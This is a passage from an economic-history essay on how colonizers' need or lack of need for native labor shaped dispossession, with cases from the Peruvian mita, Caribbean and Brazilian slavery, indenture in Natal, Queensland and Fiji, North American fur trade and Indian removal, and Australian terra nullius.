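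More than 200 communities in 16 provinces had to supply one-seventh of their adult men each year, so each man would serve about once in seven years. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) gives quotas of 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. A conscript served for a year, normally alternating one week in the mine with two weeks of rest. He earned a third to a half of an ordinary laborer's wage, according to *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2021). Families often went too. One journey from the province of Chucuito took two months and involved 7,000 people.

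Toledo tried to limit the damage from tribute and the labor draft. Spanish officials blamed excessive tribute for the fall in population, so he sent inspectors to find out how much each group could pay and still feed itself. He also had officials calculate how many conscripts the mines needed, because they knew that earlier mining ventures had devastated the Caribbean. But when the draft threatened native lives, the Crown repeatedly put its silver revenue first.

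Native lords had to deliver the men and, if they fell short, pay enough silver to hire substitutes. Some communities near Potosí regularly paid in silver. Parinacochas bought an exemption with higher tribute, and the people of Jauja refused to report until the Spaniards relented. Many people moved away. A man who did so lost his land and his place in the community, but as an outsider, or *forastero*, he was exempt from the draft. Forasteros eventually made up about 40 percent of the native population.

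Officials were slow to lower quotas when a community lost men. If a community of 700 men owed 100 and half of the men died or fled, the remaining 350 still had to send 100. Each then served about twice in seven years, which gave him more reason to flee.

Several viceroys counted the men in the provinces subject to the mita during the seventeenth century and found between 45 and 80 percent fewer than in 1572. These counts are unreliable because local officials hid people to use their labor. Carpio and Guerrero therefore studied surnames, which Andeans first received when Spaniards baptized them. Children inherit the father's surname, so a name disappears from a district if every man who bears it dies without children or moves away, and later births cannot bring it back. On the 2011 electoral roll, districts just inside the mita area had about 37 percent fewer surnames than districts just outside.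 The method cannot distinguish deaths from departures, but it suggests that the old reports of a collapse were not much exaggerated.

### Whether the damage lasted

Carpio and Guerrero borrowed their comparison from Dell, who asked whether the mita still affected living standards two centuries after Spain abolished it in 1812. Dell used only a stretch of the mita boundary in southern Peru where altitude, the share of indigenous people and 1572 tribute rates are similar on both sides. Comparing all subject districts with all exempt ones would be misleading, because the mita targeted highland communities. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, a sudden difference in living standards there is probably an effect of the mita.

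Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower on the mita side, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. The consumption figure is less certain than the stunting figure because, when Dell controlled for location most flexibly, the estimate stayed about as large but became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Dell suggested that large estates explain the gap. The colonial government kept them out of mita districts so that they would not compete for conscripts. Elsewhere, landowners with secure titles later lobbied for roads, while villagers in former mita districts lacked such titles and lost much of their land. *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies* (Agüero and Campanario, 2023) found that the gap widened after 2000, although cash transfers closed it for the youngest and poorest households.

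Abad and Maurer's *The long shadow of history* (2025) disputes the finding. It follows 500 native settlements across modern Peru and covers both the encomienda and the mita. Settlements subject to forced labor lost population relative to others during the first century but recovered before independence. The study found no lasting differences in literacy, landownership, roads or economic activity measured by lights at night.

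*The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025) argues that Dell's boundary never existed. It says colonial provinces were defined by the people who belonged to them, so communities subject to the mita were interspersed with exempt ones, and Dell misclassified some of them. The paper reports that Dell criticized its historical data in turn. Random misclassification would normally hide a real difference rather than create one, so it does not explain the large gap Dell found. But if the boundary is wrong, some other difference between the two areas may be responsible for the gap, and the surname study would have the same problem.

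Carpio and Guerrero conclude that the mita depopulated the communities that supplied its workers, as do Abad and Maurer. Carpio and Guerrero find that the mita districts still have far fewer people today, but Abad and Maurer find that the difference in population had disappeared before Spanish rule ended.

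## Enslaved and indentured workers brought in to replace native labor

Mine owners at Potosí kept taking workers from Andean villages because no other labor was as cheap. Colonists in the Caribbean and Brazil could replace native workers with enslaved and indentured workers from overseas. Native people there therefore became less valuable to the colonists, but what happened to them afterward varied a great deal.

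### From native captives to enslaved Africans

On Hispaniola the first replacements were other native people. As the Taíno died, the island's governor asked the Crown for permission to raid the "useless islands nearby" in the Lesser Antilles, according to Monteiro's *Labor Systems, 1492-1850*. By 1515 raiders were also seizing people on the coasts of Central and South America, and in 1516 eight slaving expeditions left San Juan in Puerto Rico. The raiders took captives and did not settle, so a demand for labor could ruin a society even if nobody wanted its land.

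The raids became less attractive because captives died quickly when Spaniards moved them to places with diseases new to them, and because traders could now supply Africans. Around 1530, the 18 largest sugar mills on Hispaniola had 1,870 African slaves, 427 Spanish wage earners and about 200 native workers.

Planters in Brazil made the same change more slowly. The Tupi peoples of the coast raided one another for prisoners, whom they killed in rituals. The Portuguese "ransomed" such prisoners for axes, scissors and glass beads and kept them as slaves, according to a review on Not Even Past. When barter no longer supplied enough people, colonists hunted for slaves themselves. A smallpox epidemic in 1562 reportedly killed 30,000 people within two or three months. Other native people withdrew inland as the fighting grew worse, according to a passage from the historian Edwin Williamson on the blog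 Far Outliers (2022). The king declared the Indians free in 1570, but colonists largely ignored him.

Meanwhile, the planters needed more and more workers. Schwartz (2005), in *A Commonwealth Within Itself*, counts 60 sugar mills in Brazil in 1570 and 346 in 1629. Between about 1560 and 1620, Africans gradually replaced native workers in the mills, though some natives stayed on or near the plantations as forced laborers, peasants or wage earners.

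The Portuguese had also wanted the land. In the captaincy of Bahia, military campaigns under Mem de Sá, governor from 1557 to 1572, destroyed native peoples around the bay. Officials then granted much of the land to colonists, some of whom built mills on it. The mills still depended on native slaves at the time, so the colonists were driving native societies from the coast while exploiting native workers.

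### Why planters bought Africans

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* database puts the number of Africans shipped between 1501 and 1866 at 12,521,337. Ships under the Portuguese or Brazilian flag carried 5.8 million of them, and British ships carried 3.3 million. The trade grew from about 350,000 people in the first quarter of the seventeenth century to 2 million in the last quarter of the eighteenth. These figures are estimates, because few voyages left complete records and, as Eltis and Lachance (2010) explain in *Estimates of the Size and Direction of Transatlantic Slave Trade*, researchers had to infer many routes and numbers.

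About 10.7 million captives reached the Americas alive (Eltis 2007, *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*). Brazil took about 40 percent of the trade. Less than 4 percent of the captives landed in North America (Eltis and Richardson 2022, *Major regions where captives disembarked*).

Wolfe argued that colonists preferred Africans because they had no kin nearby to shelter them if they escaped. The retreat of native Brazilians into the interior supports this explanation, but the Caribbean slave raids fit it less well. Captives taken from the South American mainland to Hispaniola were also far from home, yet Spanish buyers still turned to Africans. Africans also ran away when they could, and in seventeenth-century Brazil thousands lived in the fugitive settlements of Palmares. Many Africans had already survived smallpox and other infections that were new to the Americas. Distance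 from home made escape harder, but resistance to disease probably mattered at least as much.

Planters could also make more money from slaves in sugar than in most other crops. *Once Upon a Time in the Americas*, by Engerman and Sokoloff (2011), attributes this to gang labor, which made large plantations especially efficient. Sugar planters could therefore pay more for a slave than grain farmers could. In Brazil the harvest lasted about nine months and planting filled much of the rest of the year, so an owner rarely had to feed idle workers.

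None of this explains why planters did not enslave Europeans. Eltis argues that seizing people in Europe would have cost much less than sending ships to Africa, yet nobody seriously considered it. Most societies allowed only outsiders to be slaves, as Ronnback (2020) notes in *Slave Trades out of Africa*. Europeans treated all other Europeans as insiders, whereas African sellers counted fewer people as insiders and would sell people from other African societies. Eltis considers this difference a cause of the trade that economics cannot easily explain. The payoff comparison also omits this difference, because it assumes that a colonizer will enslave anyone whose labor is profitable.

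### Indenture after abolition

Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1834 and ended the compulsory "apprenticeship" of former slaves in 1838. Where land was available, many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves, as Domar's model predicts. Planters then recruited workers in India under indenture, a contract that bound a migrant to an employer for a fixed term in return for passage.

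Indenture was already an old practice when colonies began recruiting Indian workers in the nineteenth century. Engerman and Sokoloff estimate that at least three-quarters of European migrants to colonial British America came as indentured servants. A recruit in Calcutta or Madras usually agreed to work for five years on a plantation that officials chose for him. He received a fixed wage, housing and medical care, and in several colonies he could claim a passage home after ten years. Missing work or leaving the estate without permission was a crime, and a magistrate could fine or imprison him for it.

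An indentured worker was better off than a slave in that his service ended and his children did not belong to his employer. But an employer who had a claim on a worker for only five years had little reason to protect his health beyond that time. Yeager also saw this problem in the encomienda.

More than a million Indians left under such contracts before India stopped recruitment in 1917. About 450,000 went to Mauritius, 240,000 to British Guiana, 150,000 to Natal, 145,000 to Trinidad and 60,000 to Fiji. Planters elsewhere used similar contracts. As many as 100,000 Chinese workers entered Cuba in the mid-nineteenth century, according to Monteiro. Mauritius had no native population, and in the Caribbean the Indians mostly replaced former slaves, so the effect on native people is easier to see in Natal, Queensland and Fiji.

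### Natal: workers who could refuse

Britain annexed Natal, on the southeast coast of Africa, in 1843. Zulu-speaking Africans greatly outnumbered the colonists there, yet sugar planters constantly complained of a labor shortage. African households had cattle and fields on land the government set aside for them, on unoccupied Crown land, or on farms whose absentee owners charged them rent. They could pay the government's hut tax by selling grain or an animal. Some men worked for planters for a few months at a time, but few would commit to a long season of cutting cane for low wages.

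Many settlers wanted the government to turn the African reserves into labor reserves by shrinking them. The government was reluctant because it depended on the hut tax and feared a war. From 1860 the planters imported Indian workers instead.

With Indian workers available, the sugar planters had less urgent need to force Africans off their land. Replacement labor thus gave some protection to Africans who still had their own farms. The protection did not last, because white farmers and, later, mine owners still wanted African labor, and settlers still wanted African land.

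Settlers also objected when Indians finished their contracts and stayed on as farmers and traders. In 1895 Natal imposed an annual tax of £3 on newly indentured workers who stayed after their term without signing a new contract. The tax was heavy for a laborer and was meant to push him into another contract or back to India.

### Queensland: removing the replacements

Queensland planters used workers from overseas instead of local ones on land that settlers were taking from Aboriginal people. Between 1863 and 1904, recruiters brought about 62,000 Pacific Islanders to the colony, mostly from the Solomon Islands and what is now Vanuatu. Recruiters kidnapped some of them, especially in the early years, but others signed up willingly and came back for a second term. The usual contract paid £6 a year for three years. Perhaps a quarter of the workers died in Queensland, mainly from infectious disease.

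Imported labor cannot have caused most of the dispossession. Pastoralists had taken much of the colony before the sugar industry was large, and they later used Aboriginal workers on their cattle stations. At most, bringing in islanders removed a reason for planters to keep Aboriginal people nearby.

In 1901 the new Australian parliament ordered recruitment of the islanders to stop and most of those who remained to be deported. It subsidized sugar grown by white workers to offset their higher wages. Several thousand islanders had to leave, although they held hardly any land. Labor unions wanted their jobs for white workers, and most politicians wanted a white Australia. So once employers can do without a group of people, others can have reasons besides land to remove them. Here the reasons were partly the islanders' jobs and partly a belief about who belonged in the country, which the payoff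 comparison does not include.

### Fiji: native people whom planters did not need

Fiji is the best test of what happens when colonizers do not need native workers. Its high chiefs, led by Seru Cakobau, ceded the islands to Britain in October 1874. Early the next year measles killed perhaps 40,000 of about 150,000 Fijians. The around 2,000 Europeans living there, many of them cotton planters ruined by falling prices, wanted land and cheap labor.

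Sir Arthur Gordon, who arrived as governor of Fiji in June 1875, limited European settlers' access to both land and Fijian labor. He stopped further sales of native land and had officials examine existing European claims. They confirmed about half of the claimed area, and Fijian owners kept more than four-fifths of the land. Gordon also restricted the hiring of Fijians to work away from their villages, because he thought plantation work would break up their society.

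Gordon had previously governed Trinidad and Mauritius, where Indians worked the plantations, and he arranged for Fiji to bring them in too. The first ship arrived in 1879. The Colonial Sugar Refining Company of Sydney, which also operated in Queensland, opened its first Fijian mill in 1882. About 60,000 Indians had come by 1916, when the last ship arrived, and they did most of the work in the cane fields.

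Wolfe notes the settlers' low opinion of Fijian workers but leaves out the government's part. Planters had employed Fijians before Gordon became governor and would have hired more if he had let them.

Nobody drove the Fijians from the islands or set out to destroy them, though by the reasoning of the opening question they should have been in danger, since the main industry could do without them. Their number fell from about 115,000 in 1881 to 84,000 in 1921, but repeated epidemics and high infant mortality account for much of the decline. The government tried to find the causes and reduce the deaths, and the population later recovered.

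The Fijians were also of some use to the government. Gordon had each province pay its tax in crops such as copra, the dried flesh of coconuts, which officials then sold. This tax made up a substantial part of the colony's revenue in the early years. It became less important as the sugar industry grew, but the Fijians kept their land.

Historians can point to several reasons for this, and the evidence for them is uneven. The terms of cession explain only part of it. The deed recognized Fijians' claim to land they used or would probably need but gave the Crown the rest of the unsold land, so a governor who favored settlers could have claimed a great deal. A later governor, Everard im Thurn, tried to open the land to buyers, and Europeans bought about 100,000 acres after 1905. Gordon, by then a member of the House of Lords, protested, and the Colonial Office stopped the sales.

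The episode is good evidence that policy mattered, because sales rose and fell as it changed while the deed stayed the same. It also shows that Gordon's policy needed support in London to outlast him.

The power of the chiefs is also a well-supported explanation. Gordon had few British officials and governed the provinces through Fijian chiefs, who collected taxes and kept order. When people in the hills of the main island rose against the new government in 1876, he defeated them largely with Fijian troops. Taking the chiefs' land would have meant fighting the people he relied on. But strong chiefs did not protect their followers in every colony. Andean lords had delivered men to the mines. In Fiji the government wanted taxes and order from the chiefs, who could supply both without giving up land or sending men to the plantations.

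The small number of settlers also mattered. In 1881 there were about 2,700 Europeans, and they had no elected assembly that could overrule the governor. Some of them campaigned to join New Zealand or an Australian colony, where settlers controlled the government. But there were so few settlers partly because of the land policy. Engerman and Sokoloff describe something similar in Uganda, where Britain granted much of the land to local chiefs and few Europeans settled, while in neighboring Kenya it offered land to white farmers.

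The evidence on the cost of war is less direct. Britain had fought long, expensive wars over land in New Zealand in the 1860s and did not want to repeat them. The 1876 campaign was cheap only because most Fijians did not join the uprising. No governor tried a general seizure of land, which might have united Fijians.

Sugar also took up only a small part of the islands, mainly river flats and coastal plains, and planters could lease what they needed. Many Indians leased Fijian land after their contracts ended and grew cane on it for the company's mills. The payoff comparison leaves out leasing. If a colonizer can rent land for less than it would cost to drive out its owners, he gains nothing by removing them, even when he has no use for their labor.

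In Queensland the same company also bought cane that imported workers had grown, but settlers there wanted most of the usable land and the government recognized no Aboriginal title to it. In both Queensland and Fiji, replacement labor took away one reason for keeping native people. It increased the danger of removal only where colonizers also wanted what those people had, and in Fiji colonizers could rent enough land.

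## North America: from the fur trade to Indian removal

Fijians kept most of their land partly because planters could rent what they needed. Many of the first Europeans in North America needed even less land, since they had come to buy furs from the people who lived there. Merchants profited from the furs these people supplied, and governments valued them as allies in war. By the 1830s the United States had little use for them as suppliers or allies and was spending tens of millions of dollars to move them west of the Mississippi River.

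### Why fur merchants needed native partners

European hatters made their best felt from the soft underfur of beavers. By the end of the seventeenth century, hunters had badly depleted the European beaver, and the finest pelts came from the cold country around Hudson Bay. In the account of the economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, Native people there trapped the animals, prepared the pelts and carried them to the coastal posts of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670. They also supplied the posts with fish and fowl. French traders went inland to buy closer to the hunters. Earlier in the seventeenth century, the French had relied on Huron-Wendat, Algonquin and Innu allies to collect and process furs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fur Trade*.

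For a time native people also did part of the hatters' work by wearing beaver pelts as coats. A fresh pelt had long, stiff guard hairs that were hard to remove, but after a year or more of wear these hairs fell out and the underfur became easier to felt. Between 1713 and 1726 a worn pelt sold in Britain for an average of 6.6 shillings and a fresh one for 5.5. Then felt makers learned to treat fresh pelts with mercury salts, and from 1730 worn pelts were nearly always cheaper. The new technique made this native contribution much less valuable, but the trade still needed people to catch beaver.

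The company's largest post, York Factory, drew furs from nearly a million square kilometers, where perhaps 8,600 native people lived. A few dozen Englishmen could not have trapped such an area. Carlos and Lewis (2001) argue in *Agents of their Own Desires* that neither side could coerce the other and that ownership of land was not at issue. War interrupted the supply of furs, so the company encouraged peace and set up separate posts for peoples who were enemies.

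Native buyers often turned down poor goods. In 1740 they spent 44 percent of their income at York Factory on guns, powder, knives and other equipment, and 9 percent on household goods such as kettles and blankets. Another 24 percent went to tobacco and alcohol, and the rest to cloth and other luxuries. When French traders moved into the area in the late 1730s, hunters could use the competition to get better terms. By the early 1750s the same furs bought about 60 percent more goods than before the French arrived.

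In the payoff comparison, a colonizer gained nothing by leaving people alone, but trade could make doing so profitable. Suppose each person supplies furs that earn a merchant 5 a year after he has paid for them. Removal yielded 4 on the sheep frontier with costly confinement, so leaving people where they were would be more profitable. If the furs earned only 3, it would not be. But the merchant and the settler were usually different people, and a settler who wanted a farm lost nothing when the merchant's trade collapsed.

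### Allies in the wars between empires

Native people were also valuable as soldiers. Around 1760 New France had about 70,000 colonists, while the British colonies to the south had well over a million. The French could hold the interior only with native allies, whom they supplied with guns and gifts. Britain and Spain also sought native allies, if only to keep them from joining the other side.

*The Middle Ground*, by the historian Richard White, covers the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815. White used the phrase for both the region and the way its peoples accommodated one another. French officials and Algonquian-speaking peoples often misunderstood each other's customs, but they turned these misunderstandings into practices that both could accept. For example, French law required that a killer be executed, while Algonquian custom usually let his kin make amends with gifts. The two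 sides worked out a ceremony in which a community handed over the killer and the French governor pardoned him.

White thought that such arrangements depended on a weak state, a rough balance of power, and each side needing something the other had. They also required that neither side be able to get its way by force. These conditions do not include goodwill, so the arrangements were likely to fail once one side became much stronger.

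Native nations still had considerable power after France lost Canada in 1763. When the British commander cut back on gifts to them, a group of nations captured most of the British forts west of the Appalachians, and Britain resumed the gifts. The new United States had little money and hardly any army. In 1791 an alliance of nations in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote the next year that it would be cheaper to send troops against trespassing settlers than to fight an Indian war for their benefit.

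### Fewer furs, fewer allies and more settlers

The higher prices that hunters received also led them to kill too many beaver. Fort Albany, another Hudson's Bay Company post, took in about 19,000 pelts a year between 1700 and 1720 but 3,600 in 1770. At York Factory the annual average fell from 35,000 in the 1720s to 15,500 in the 1760s. Carlos and Lewis estimated the beaver population with a standard model in which X beavers increase by aX − bX² a year, where a and b are constants. The increase is largest when the population is half of what the land can support. They estimated that after the 1730s the population fell to about a quarter of what the land could support, and at that size it could replace only three-quarters as many animals a year as it could at half.

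In *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, Carlos and Lewis (1993) found no overhunting at Churchill, where the Hudson's Bay Company faced no French competition. Custom may also have weakened the incentive to conserve beaver. Outsiders could not trap for trade on another group's territory, but they could take beaver there for food, so a hunter who spared an animal might be leaving it for someone else. Encomenderos who expected to lose their workers had a similar reason not to conserve them.

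In the nineteenth century silk replaced beaver in fashionable hats. Farther south, merchants had bought deerskins, and many native hunters owed them money. In 1803 Jefferson recommended that the government encourage such debts so that the debtors would sell land to pay them. In 1805 Choctaw leaders ceded about 4 million acres for $50,000, and nearly all of the money went to a British trading firm that they owed. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model predicts such sales, because in it a people that depends on settlers' goods is more willing to sell land.

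Native nations lost their other source of leverage when imperial rivalry ended. France sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803. In the War of 1812, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh led a native confederacy on Britain's side until American troops killed him in 1813. In the peace talks, Britain demanded a native buffer state near the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand. OUPblog attributes Britain's retreat from its harsh terms to stubborn American negotiators and British reluctance to keep paying for a war against the United States alone. Peace came in 1815, and four years later Spain agreed to cede Florida. The nations east of the Mississippi no longer had a rival power nearby willing to arm them.

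Fighting for the United States did not protect Native people from losing land either. In 1814, several hundred Cherokees helped the American general Andrew Jackson defeat a faction of the Creeks. Jackson then imposed a treaty that took more than 20 million acres, including land belonging to Creeks who had fought on his side.

The population of the United States grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 12.9 million in 1830. Alabama had about 128,000 inhabitants in 1820, not counting its native nations, and 310,000 ten years later.

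The decline of the fur trade seems to have been the least dangerous of these changes on its own. Beaver were scarce around Hudson Bay by 1770, but the Cree and their neighbors stayed on most of their land for another century. Some trade continued, and the harsh winters meant that few settlers wanted to farm there, unlike in the Southeast, where the land was good for cotton.

### Georgia, cotton and the Removal Act

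*Unworthy Republic* (Saunt, 2020) traces how the federal government organized the expulsion of native peoples from the East in the 1830s. Most of the political pressure came from the South, where landowners and politicians wanted to open tribal land to slavery and cotton (Jenkins and Gray, 2023). Georgia, which pressed hardest, had given up its claims farther west in 1802 in return for a federal promise to end native title within the state. It used lotteries to distribute land taken from native people, so many white families could hope to win a farm.

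Cotton sold for well over 20 cents a pound just after the War of 1812, and settlers rushed to newly ceded land in what people called "Alabama Fever". Prices then fell, and in 1830, the year of the Removal Act, cotton brought less than 10 cents in New Orleans. By 1835 it had recovered to about 15 cents, and federal income from all public land sales rose from about $2 million in 1830 to almost $25 million in 1836. The boom probably sped up the seizures, but it cannot explain why Congress acted when it did.

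Politics explains the timing better. Lee and Saunt discuss a plan three southern senators devised in the winter of 1826–27 for states to use their own laws to make native people leave. In 1827 the Cherokees adopted a written constitution that declared them a sovereign nation. The next year, prospectors found gold on their land and Jackson won the presidency. Georgia then declared Cherokee law void and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in its courts. If a settler stole a Cherokee farmer's cattle, the farmer could no longer get them back in court. The Supreme Court ruled Georgia's laws unconstitutional in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), but the federal government did not enforce the ruling.

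The Indian Removal Act of May 1830 authorized the president to offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for native land in the East. It passed the Senate 28 to 19 and the House 102 to 97, according to the historian Jeffrey Ostler in *Trails of Tears, Plural* (*Humanities*, 2024). Slavery gave the people who wanted the land a workforce and more votes in the House, where the slave states held about twenty extra seats because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their enslaved people toward representation.

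Missionaries and women petitioners opposed the bill on Christian grounds. But Ostler argues that most opponents objected to Georgia's coercion and expected the Cherokees to move west eventually. He doubts that defeating the bill would have kept the Cherokees in their homeland, because Georgia and Jackson would have continued to push for removal.

### Deaths, costs and profits

By Ostler's count, the United States forced about 88,000 people across the Mississippi in the 1830s and 1840s. Between 12,000 and 17,000 of them, or 14 to 19 percent, died while soldiers rounded them up, in detention or on the way. *The Atlantic*'s review of Saunt's book (in Garth Greenan Gallery's *Jaune Quick-to-See Smith Reviewed in The Atlantic*) puts the toll at more than 25,000. Part of the gap may come from deaths in fighting and after arrival, which are hard to count and largely missing from Ostler's figure.

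In 1838 the army began rounding up 19,000 Cherokees under a disputed treaty that a minority of them had signed at New Echota. About 2,000 died of measles, dysentery and fevers in camps that summer, and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the journey or soon after it. Figures for the other southern nations are rougher, but common estimates are 2,000 to 4,000 deaths among the Choctaws and about 3,500 among the Creeks.

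The government also removed northern nations, although their land could not grow cotton. When some of the Sauks and Mesquakies resisted leaving Illinois, troops pursued them and killed around 260 people at the Bad Axe River in 1832. As settlers sought more of the two nations' land, the government moved them to eastern Iowa, then western Iowa, Kansas and finally Oklahoma. Their population fell from 6,500 in 1830 to 1,280 in 1860.

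Removal also cost far more than Congress expected. Congress had budgeted $500,000, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, but the government spent about $75 million, or about $850 for each person it moved. Treuer (2020), in *This Land Is Not Your Land*, reports that enforcing the act took 40 percent of federal spending in 1836. An exhibit text on Bunk puts the share at 20 percent for each of the next two years. Much of the money went to a war against the Seminoles in Florida, who held out for seven years.

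During the 1830s the government earned nearly $80 million by selling native land, about $5 million more than it spent on removal. In the payoff comparison, r was barely larger than k for the Treasury. The buyers did much better because taxpayers had paid for the removal. Treuer adds that in the 1840s this land produced 160 million pounds of cotton, or 16 percent of the national crop. Northern and foreign investors also profited, some by buying shares in companies that speculated in native land. One speculator, Eli Shorter, used debt, intimidation and identity theft to take farms from Creek families.

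### Who worked the land afterward

Planters had enslaved people ready to work the land. *Financing Dispossession* (2019), Saunt's study of these investors, describes enslaved people growing cotton on land that native people had owned only months or years before. The combined enslaved population of Alabama and Mississippi rose from about 183,000 in 1830 to 449,000 in 1840. Traders had bought many of these people in Virginia, Maryland and other older slave states, separating them from their families.

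Colonists in the South had once seen native people as useful workers. Between 1670 and 1715 traders in Carolina bought tens of thousands of native captives and shipped many of them to other colonies. By 1830 planters could buy American-born slaves instead, so removal took away no labor they were counting on. Slavery also increased the danger to native people because a planter who could buy workers could farm far more land than his own family could, and so would pay more for it.

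### What the Cherokees' success did not protect

Officials had long told native people that they could keep a place in the United States if they took up farming, Christianity and written law. The Cherokees went further than almost any other nation. They had a written language, a newspaper, a constitution and many productive farms. Some of the wealthier families grew cotton, and in 1835 Cherokees held about 1,600 enslaved people.

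Georgia stepped up its campaign for removal after the Cherokees adopted their constitution. Such changes should have made removal less urgent if settlers had objected mainly to native customs. The timing suggests that they wanted the land, since a prosperous Cherokee Nation that had improved its fields and had no intention of leaving was a bigger obstacle to getting it. Cotton growing did not require removal, because Cherokee planters were already selling cotton, but removal changed who received the income.

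Racial contempt contributed to removal. Snyder (2018), in *How the Forced Removal of the Southeast's Indians Turned Native Lands into Slave Plantations*, notes that supporters of removal took up a new theory that differences between peoples were inborn and permanent, which made the Cherokees' achievements seem irrelevant. But white Americans also despised many native communities that the government never tried to evict. Ostler lists the Lumbees of North Carolina, the Mashpees of Massachusetts and the Shinnecocks of Long Island, among others. Most of these communities were small and held little land. In Michigan, where demand for land was weaker than in Georgia, only 651 of some 8,000 native people moved west. Contempt was common to all these cases, so it explains the differences between them less well than land does.

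### The claim that removal protected native people

Jackson and other defenders of removal said it would save native people. They argued that native nations surrounded by white settlers were dying out, and that only distance could give them time to adapt. Settlers did endanger native people, and Saunt acknowledges in an essay on Bunk that some native people who understood the risks believed moving was in their best interest.

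However, the native population east of the Mississippi was growing before removal, not dying out. Much of the danger also came from the governments that offered removal as the remedy. Georgia had taken away the Cherokees' legal protection, and the federal government seldom used its power to expel squatters. It eventually spent $75 million on removal, some of which could have paid for troops to guard the treaty boundaries.

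The way officials ran the journeys is further evidence against the claim. They hired the lowest bidders as contractors and barely supervised them. Snyder quotes one contractor who boasted that he had never issued a single ration, though the government had paid him almost $20,000. Officers could not take full medicine chests or, in most cases, employ doctors. In an excerpt from Saunt's book, an auditor refuses to reimburse an official who had bought $35 of medicine to keep sick people from dying on the road. The government later replaced many contractors with army officers, so it was not wholly indifferent to the deaths, but it kept moving people.

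Distance did not keep settlers away for long either. The Sauks and Mesquakies received a "permanent home" in Kansas in 1846 and faced a new wave of settlers eight years later. To make room for the Native people it sent west, the government also pushed the Osages onto a small reservation. By 1857 only 3,500 Osages were left, down from 5,000 or 6,000 two decades earlier.

Ostler considers the policy genocide. He accepts that Jackson did not design it to kill people, but argues that a government that continues a policy after seeing it destroy whole communities intends that result. It is debatable whether intent inferred this way would meet the Genocide Convention's test. The claim that the policy was meant to protect Native people is much harder to defend, since a government that wanted to save them would have had reason to stop once so many had died.

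## Australia: terra nullius, frontier killing and Aboriginal station workers

From 1788 Britain treated Australia as land without owners, a doctrine that lawyers now call terra nullius. It signed no treaties with Aboriginal people and did not pay them for their land. The United States, by contrast, signed treaties with the native nations it removed and paid something for their land, even where it had forced them to sell.

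Treating Australia as terra nullius broke with Britain's usual practice, as the legal historian Stuart Banner (2005) shows in *Why Terra Nullius?* When James Cook sailed for the Pacific in 1768, the government's secret instructions allowed him to claim inhabited places only "with the consent of the natives". In the 1780s, officials looking for somewhere to send convicts first considered West Africa. Their agent arranged to buy an island in the Gambia River for £7 10s a year and handed out another £375 in goods to people who disputed the sale. At a second site, in what is now Namibia, officials expected to pay rent.

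Reports from Cook's voyage persuaded the British government that it could settle Australia without buying land. Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks had seen only small groups along the east coast in 1770, and Banks guessed that the interior was empty because people could hardly live there without fish. Cook reported that the inhabitants grew no crops, and many educated Europeans believed that property in land began with farming. The inhabitants also ignored the goods Cook's crew left them, so Banks concluded that Britain had nothing to offer in exchange for land. He answered "Certainly not" when asked whether the inhabitants could stop 500 men from settling. The first governor, Arthur Phillip, therefore had orders to secure his party against attack and start cultivating.

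Banner stresses that governments in North America bought land partly because fighting for it would have cost more. In the payoff comparison, buying land is one way to lower the cost of removal, k. If people seem unable to fight, k is already low and buying saves nothing. It also mattered who arrived first. The earliest British settlers in North America and New Zealand came in small, weak groups that had to buy land, whereas in Australia the government landed with soldiers.

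Much of what Cook and Banks reported was wrong. Phillip soon found far more people than he had expected, and colonists learned that each group had its own territory. One man, Bennelong, told the colony's judge that he had inherited an island near Sydney Cove from his father. In 1807 Governor Philip Gidley King privately called Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil". But by then colonists held farms under grants from the Crown, and admitting that the Crown had not owned the land would have put every grant in doubt. Banner notes that even critics of the policy generally asked for compensation or reserves, not for government recognition of Aboriginal ownership.

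### Batman's agreement, the courts and Mabo

In 1835 John Batman, a grazier from Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania), tried to buy more than half a million acres near Port Phillip Bay from the Aboriginal inhabitants. Several men put their marks on deeds in return for yearly payments of blankets, knives, clothing and other goods. The sale was hardly fair, and the men may have thought they were only allowing Batman's party to visit and use the land. The governor of New South Wales, Richard Bourke, declared such agreements void and treated the buyers as trespassers on Crown land.

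Batman's partners hired a well-known barrister, who doubted that the land belonged to the Crown. The government's lawyers replied that no private person could buy land from native owners in a British colony, so the deeds were worthless whoever owned the land. That argument still allowed the Crown to buy the land, but the Colonial Office denied that there was any native title to buy. Settlers stayed at Port Phillip anyway, and their camp grew into Melbourne.

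In the same year, the Colonial Office told the organizers of South Australia that it had no grounds to dispute Aboriginal title there. The organizers promised to protect Aboriginal land rights "wherever such right may be found to exist", but they sold the land without finding that any such right existed.

Courts upheld the Crown's position for more than a century. In 1847 the Supreme Court of New South Wales ruled that the Crown owned all land it had not yet granted. The High Court rejected that position only in 1992, when it ruled in favor of Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Torres Strait. Six of the seven judges held that Australian law could recognize native title that had existed before colonization. But native title no longer existed where governments had already sold the land outright, as they had in most towns and farming districts. Lavery (2015) points out that the court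 rejected terra nullius as a rule about property but kept it as the basis of Britain's claim to sovereignty.

Historians dispute whether the term "terra nullius" belongs in an account of the early colony. According to Honest History's *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (2021), nobody used it until at least the 1890s, and Attwood argues that the idea does not explain how Britain justified the occupation at the time. Officials did use similar language. In 1819 the government's law officers described New South Wales as "desert and uninhabited" when Britain took it, but they were settling a quarrel over the governor's power to tax colonists. The dispute is more about what officials thought than what they did, since Britain took the land without buying it in either case.

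### Sheep, convicts and the war in Tasmania

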